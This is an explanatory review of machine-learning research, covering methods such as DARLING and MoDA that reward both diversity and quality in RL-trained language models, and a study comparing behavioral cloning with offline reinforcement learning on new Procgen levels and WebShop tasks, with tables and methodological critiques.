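An ordinary reward model scores each answer on its own, so ten copies of a good joke get the same total reward as ten different jokes of equal quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that also rewards answers for being different. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones say essentially the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how many of the others it differs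 from, so a bad answer gets little reward however unusual it is.

The table compares DARLING with GRPO, which rewards only quality. "Distinct answers" is the average number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge and a correction for length.

| Llama model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
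| 8B | Before RL | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70B | Before RL | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

One example also suggests a possible drawback. A user asked for a single store that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but added a long justification each time.

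*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that lets the user choose between varied answers and a single answer. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar answer given in another role, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without a role, the model answers normally.

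When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 after. Its average score on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. MoDA's main variety score is less convincing because it measures similarity of meaning in much the same way as the training bonus.

The trade-off may be inherent, because at a small β the objective favors a few top-scoring answers even if training works perfectly. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2026 work by GX-Chen and colleagues, which finds that the target of RL with a KL penalty has a single peak by construction. The trade-off may instead reflect poor current methods, and DARLING and MoDA support this view by improving quality and variety together. But because both add variety to the reward, they show only that RL can preserve variety, which leaves open whether the standard RLHF objective would.

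Kirk and colleagues suspected both views were partly right. They expected some trade-off to remain even with the best possible methods, but thought current methods were not yet that good.

### Where variety matters

Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for story writing, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and systems that sample many answers and keep the best. A red-teaming model that keeps producing the same attack will miss other weaknesses, and sampling the same wrong answer again doesn't help find a better one. The later quality-filtered results weaken this advice, because an RLHF model can offer more usable variety if most of an SFT model's answers are poor.

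Often, though, users want the same answer every time, as when they ask for Einstein's birthday. A model that is 80 percent sure of something should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations and "no" in the fifth. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that narrowing can help with code, where models more often write efficient programs, but can also leave a model writing only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. Kirk and colleagues consider variety less important in summarization, the task behind the RLHF study's diversity results.

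## Can agents trained on recorded behaviour cope with new environments?

When Mediratta and colleagues tested agents in new environments, those trained only on recordings did worse than an agent that had learned by acting. Of the six offline methods in the study, behavioral cloning, which only copies the recorded actions, did best. Offline reinforcement learning, which is designed to improve on the recorded actions, usually did worse than behavioral cloning.

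This was unexpected, because offline reinforcement learning often outperforms cloning on imperfect recordings when researchers train and test agents in the same environment. One earlier dataset, from the dungeon game NetHack, had a new dungeon in every game, and cloning did better there too. But that dataset didn't clearly separate training dungeons from test dungeons, and training a good agent on it took a lot of computation.

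### The benchmark

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that generate their levels from a number called a seed. Each seed gives a different layout and appearance, but the rules for earning reward stay the same. The agent sees a small image of the screen and picks one of up to 15 actions. The recordings came from levels 0 to 199. The team used the next 50 levels to choose settings and tested each agent on 100 levels drawn at random from the rest.

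To make the recordings, the team used the online method PPO to train an agent for 25 million steps on the 200 training levels of each game. This agent, the "expert", then played those levels while the team recorded 1 million transitions. Each transition covers one step of play and consists of the screen, the action, the reward and whether the game ended. The team also made a larger expert dataset of 10 million transitions and a mixed-skill dataset of 1 million, which combines the expert's play with that of an earlier version that scored half as well.

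WebShop is a simulated online store with more than a million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as finding white, water-resistant Bluetooth speakers for under $50, and has to buy a matching item. A separate language model generated the search queries, so the agents learned only to choose from the results. The main dataset has 452 human shopping sessions, 398 for training and 54 for validation, and the test used 500 other instructions. The test did not hold out whole product categories, so it gives little evidence of how well the agents would shop for unfamiliar kinds of goods.

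### Six ways to learn from recordings

Behavioral cloning (BC) predicts the recorded action from the current screen. Three other methods are forms of offline reinforcement learning. They estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Standard training moves this estimate toward

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum causes trouble offline. If the network overrates an action that nobody recorded, the error spreads to earlier situations, and the agent never gets to try the action and find out. Each of the three methods deals with this differently:

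- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that the recordings suggest are likely in the current situation.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how good the best recorded actions are, without ever evaluating an unrecorded one.

The last two methods use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and take earlier steps of the game as input as well as the current one. The behavioral cloning transformer (BCT) predicts the next recorded action. The decision transformer (DT) does the same, but its input also includes how much reward the rest of the game should bring, so at test time the team could set a high target. All the Procgen networks were small, with about 1 million parameters.

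### Results on new levels

Every offline method scored lower than PPO on average, on both training and new levels. The table gives the offline methods' average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly what an agent achieves without seeing the screen and 1 is the maximum for the game. It covers the eight games for which *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) lists the values needed to convert returns to this scale. The agents in the first two columns of scores learned from the 1 million expert transitions.

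| Method | Training levels | New levels | New levels, mixed-skill data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| BCT | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| DT | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| BCQ | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| CQL | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| IQL | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The expert's recordings average 0.63 on this scale, so cloning nearly matched the expert on familiar levels, but it lost almost half its score on new ones. The table's average favours offline reinforcement learning because it includes all four games in which that approach had the highest test score with expert data (Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot). Cloning had the highest score in the other 12 of the 16 games. With mixed-skill data, cloning led in 9 games and offline reinforcement learning led in the same four as before.

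The methods rank differently by generalization gap, the drop in score from training levels to new ones. The three offline reinforcement learning methods dropped by 0.19 to 0.22, less than cloning's 0.27. They still did worse than cloning on new levels, largely because they had already done worse on the training levels. The transformers dropped the most, by about 0.34. In Miner, for example, the transformer BCT fell from 11.1 points to 1.5, while ordinary cloning fell from 12.4 to 7.9.

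Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested agents on a single level to check that they had implemented the methods correctly. Cloning did best when agents learned from expert recordings, but offline reinforcement learning matched or beat it on most games when the recordings were of mixed skill, as earlier studies had found. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results across many levels.

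### Shopping for partial credit

The WebShop results depend on whether agents are compared by score or by success rate. An agent receives a reward of up to 10 for each instruction, with partial credit for an item that meets only some of the requirements. The score is the average reward times ten, and the success rate is the share of instructions that earn the full 10.

On the training instructions, cloning had a higher score than BCQ but a slightly lower success rate. The team attributes this to BCQ buying only when it was confident, while cloning also bought doubtful items and collected partial credit. For example, if BCQ bought three perfect items in ten attempts and nothing in the other seven, it would have a score of 30 and a success rate of 30 percent. If cloning bought two perfect items and eight that earned half the reward, it would have a score of 60 and a success rate of 20 percent.

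Cloning scored highest on both measures with new instructions, but the team compared it only with BCQ and CQL, because the other methods would have needed major changes to work in WebShop. Its pages are too long for the transformers to process several at once, and IQL could not easily handle a number of possible actions that changes from page to page.

### More levels or more data?

Recording more levels helped agents cope with new ones more than recording more data from the same levels. The team kept the Procgen dataset at 1 million expert transitions but spread them over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000. Scores on new levels rose substantially for all six methods, while scores on training levels hardly changed. When the team kept 200 levels and increased the data from 1 million to 10 million transitions, scores rose only slightly and the gap between training and new levels stayed about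 the same.

Mediratta and colleagues conclude that diversity of data matters more than its amount. That is plausible, because an agent learns little about an unfamiliar level from ten more recordings of a familiar one. But the experiment changed the expert as well as the number of levels recorded. For each number of levels, the team trained a new PPO expert on that many levels and then recorded it. An expert trained on 100,000 levels can't rely on memorizing them, so its recordings may show habits that also work on new levels, and an agent could benefit from copying those habits even if it saw few levels. Recording one expert on different numbers of levels would separate the two effects.

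The largest dataset also can't contain all 100,000 levels, because 1 million transitions would leave only ten steps per level, and games last longer than that. In the 200-level data, even the game with the shortest episodes yielded fewer than 30,000 episodes per million transitions. If episodes stayed about as long, most of the 100,000 levels never appeared in the recordings. The trend still holds, but the agents saw fewer levels than the chart shows.

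The WebShop experiments give weaker support for the finding. The team used an existing imitation agent to generate between 100 and 10,000 shopping sessions, so larger datasets also contained more varied instructions. Performance rose sharply up to 500 sessions and then mostly leveled off. This may be because the agent being copied succeeded only 29 percent of the time, which limits how much a new agent can learn from more of its sessions.

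### Is the comparison with PPO fair?

PPO learned from 25 million steps of its own play, while most of the offline agents learned from 1 million transitions recorded from its final version. So the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning by acting. PPO also had more experience, and because that experience included early training, it contained more mistakes and recoveries than the recordings did.

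Mediratta and colleagues suggest that this broader experience explains PPO's advantage. In an experiment that partly tests this idea, they trained the offline methods on up to 10 million transitions from the log of PPO's training, which covers its play from first attempts to final skill. All six methods scored around zero or below, even on the training levels.

The log contains broad experience, but training on it didn't help. It also contains a lot of bad play, which cloning copies along with the good. Offline reinforcement learning should be able to tell good play from bad, but it failed too. The experiment can't show whether an agent has to see the results of its own choices or whether these methods, with these settings, just train badly on such mixed data.

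The comparison also included only one online method, PPO. The team left out newer offline methods designed for continuous control, such as setting the torque of a robot's joint, because the actions in both Procgen and WebShop are separate choices, such as one move or one click.

### Why did offline reinforcement learning fall behind copying?

The team conjectures that offline reinforcement learning is too cautious. It learns to avoid actions missing from the recordings, and on a new level, where little looks familiar, this may leave it with poor choices. Cloning has no such restriction and can do whatever worked in the most similar situation in the recordings. The team didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because offline reinforcement learning also did worse on the training levels.

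In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans, Levine and Kumar (2024) found that poor estimates of future reward often mattered less than how a method turns its estimates into a policy, or how the policy behaves in situations outside the recordings. This fits the idea that agents fail in unfamiliar situations. But Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) point out in *Generalization in offline RL* that the work concerned unfamiliar situations within the same environment, not new environments.

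Theory gives some reason to doubt that caution itself is the problem. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that pessimism, which means deliberately underestimating future reward, can help an agent in new environments. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude more specifically that generalization depends on whether the pessimism is consistent across situations that call for the same behavior, rather than on how strong it is.

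Their example is a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target at the center of a circle. The arm's base sits at one of four points on the circle in training and anywhere on the circle in the test. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which movement is best. The researchers trained a network on reward estimates that were deliberately too low. When the estimates were low in the same way at all four points, the arm scored 0.99 at new points, out of a maximum of about 1. When they were equally low but in ways that differed between the points, it scored 0.68 at new points, though it still performed perfectly at the training points.

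They also proved that, under certain conditions, consistent pessimism does no harm, however strong it is, while even mild inconsistent pessimism can do harm. The proofs assume an infinitely wide network that already acts perfectly in training, so they are only a guide to how real networks behave.

This suggests revising the conjecture. Recordings of different Procgen levels contain different actions, so a method that penalises unrecorded actions will penalise a move on one level and not on another, even where it is right on both. Weltevrede and colleagues reduced this problem for the arm by training IQL to respond identically to rotated copies of a scene. With mixed-quality recordings, its score at new points rose from 0.34 to 0.96, whereas only adding the rotated copies to the data raised it to 0.68. But they knew in advance that rotation was the relevant symmetry, and Procgen levels are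 not related to each other so simply.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the agent some trial and error without access to the real game. Its method, IMAC, uses recordings to train a model that predicts how the game responds, then lets the agent practice inside that model on the scenarios it can learn most from. IMAC beat the offline reinforcement learning methods it was compared with on new levels of seven Procgen games. Cloning scored much lower in this paper than in the earlier study (4.7 against 7.9 in Miner, for example), so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

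Cloning did best here, but it also has limits. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes agents that learn from recordings how to reach goals, but struggle when no single recording connects the starting point to the goal. For example, an agent that has seen trips from A to B and from B to C may still fail to get from A to C.

### How do the scores compare with random play?

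Keshari argues that a generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent would do by pressing buttons at random. The table compares Keshari's scores for random play with the offline methods' scores on new levels after training on expert data. The two sets of scores come from different levels made by the same generator.

| Game | Random play | BC | DT | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
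| Heist | 3.15 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.85 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 2.21 | 1.66 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 8.26 | 8.08 | 7.02 | 7.22 | 7.74 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 21.18 | 13.56 | 11.54 | 16.99 | 25.22 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 5.87 | 0.52 | 6.53 | 8.13 | 7.62 |

Heist gives 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so average scores can be read as completion rates. Random play finished about 32 percent of new levels, cloning 24 percent, and offline reinforcement learning about 5 percent. Cloning had finished about 78 percent of the training levels, but it did worse than random play on new ones, so its skill did not visibly transfer. The study's main conclusions don't depend on Heist, because cloning scored far above random play in most of the other games Keshari measured.

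Keshari's other point, that scores can depend on how the tester picks actions, could matter more. A tester can either draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tested the same PPO agents both ways on new levels. In Miner they scored 5.93 with random draws and 0.60 with the most likely action, and in Heist they scored 2.88 and 0.45. Always taking the most likely action worked better in Fruitbot, with 25.79 against 22.89, and usually in Bossfight.

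The difference between cloning and offline reinforcement learning follows a similar pattern. Cloning was far ahead in Miner and Heist, while IQL was ahead in Fruitbot and Bossfight. Methods such as BCQ and CQL normally take the action with the highest estimated value, but a cloned policy can be tested by taking its most probable action or by sampling from its action probabilities. Mediratta and colleagues don't state which they did. If they sampled actions only for cloning, some of its lead could come from that difference in testing.

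This is only a possibility. Keshari's agents had trained for just 8 million steps and often gave several actions similar probabilities, so the rule mattered more for them than it would for a clone of a fully trained expert. Keshari's audit of twelve Procgen codebases didn't include this study's code, but that code is public, so anyone could rerun all six methods under both rules.
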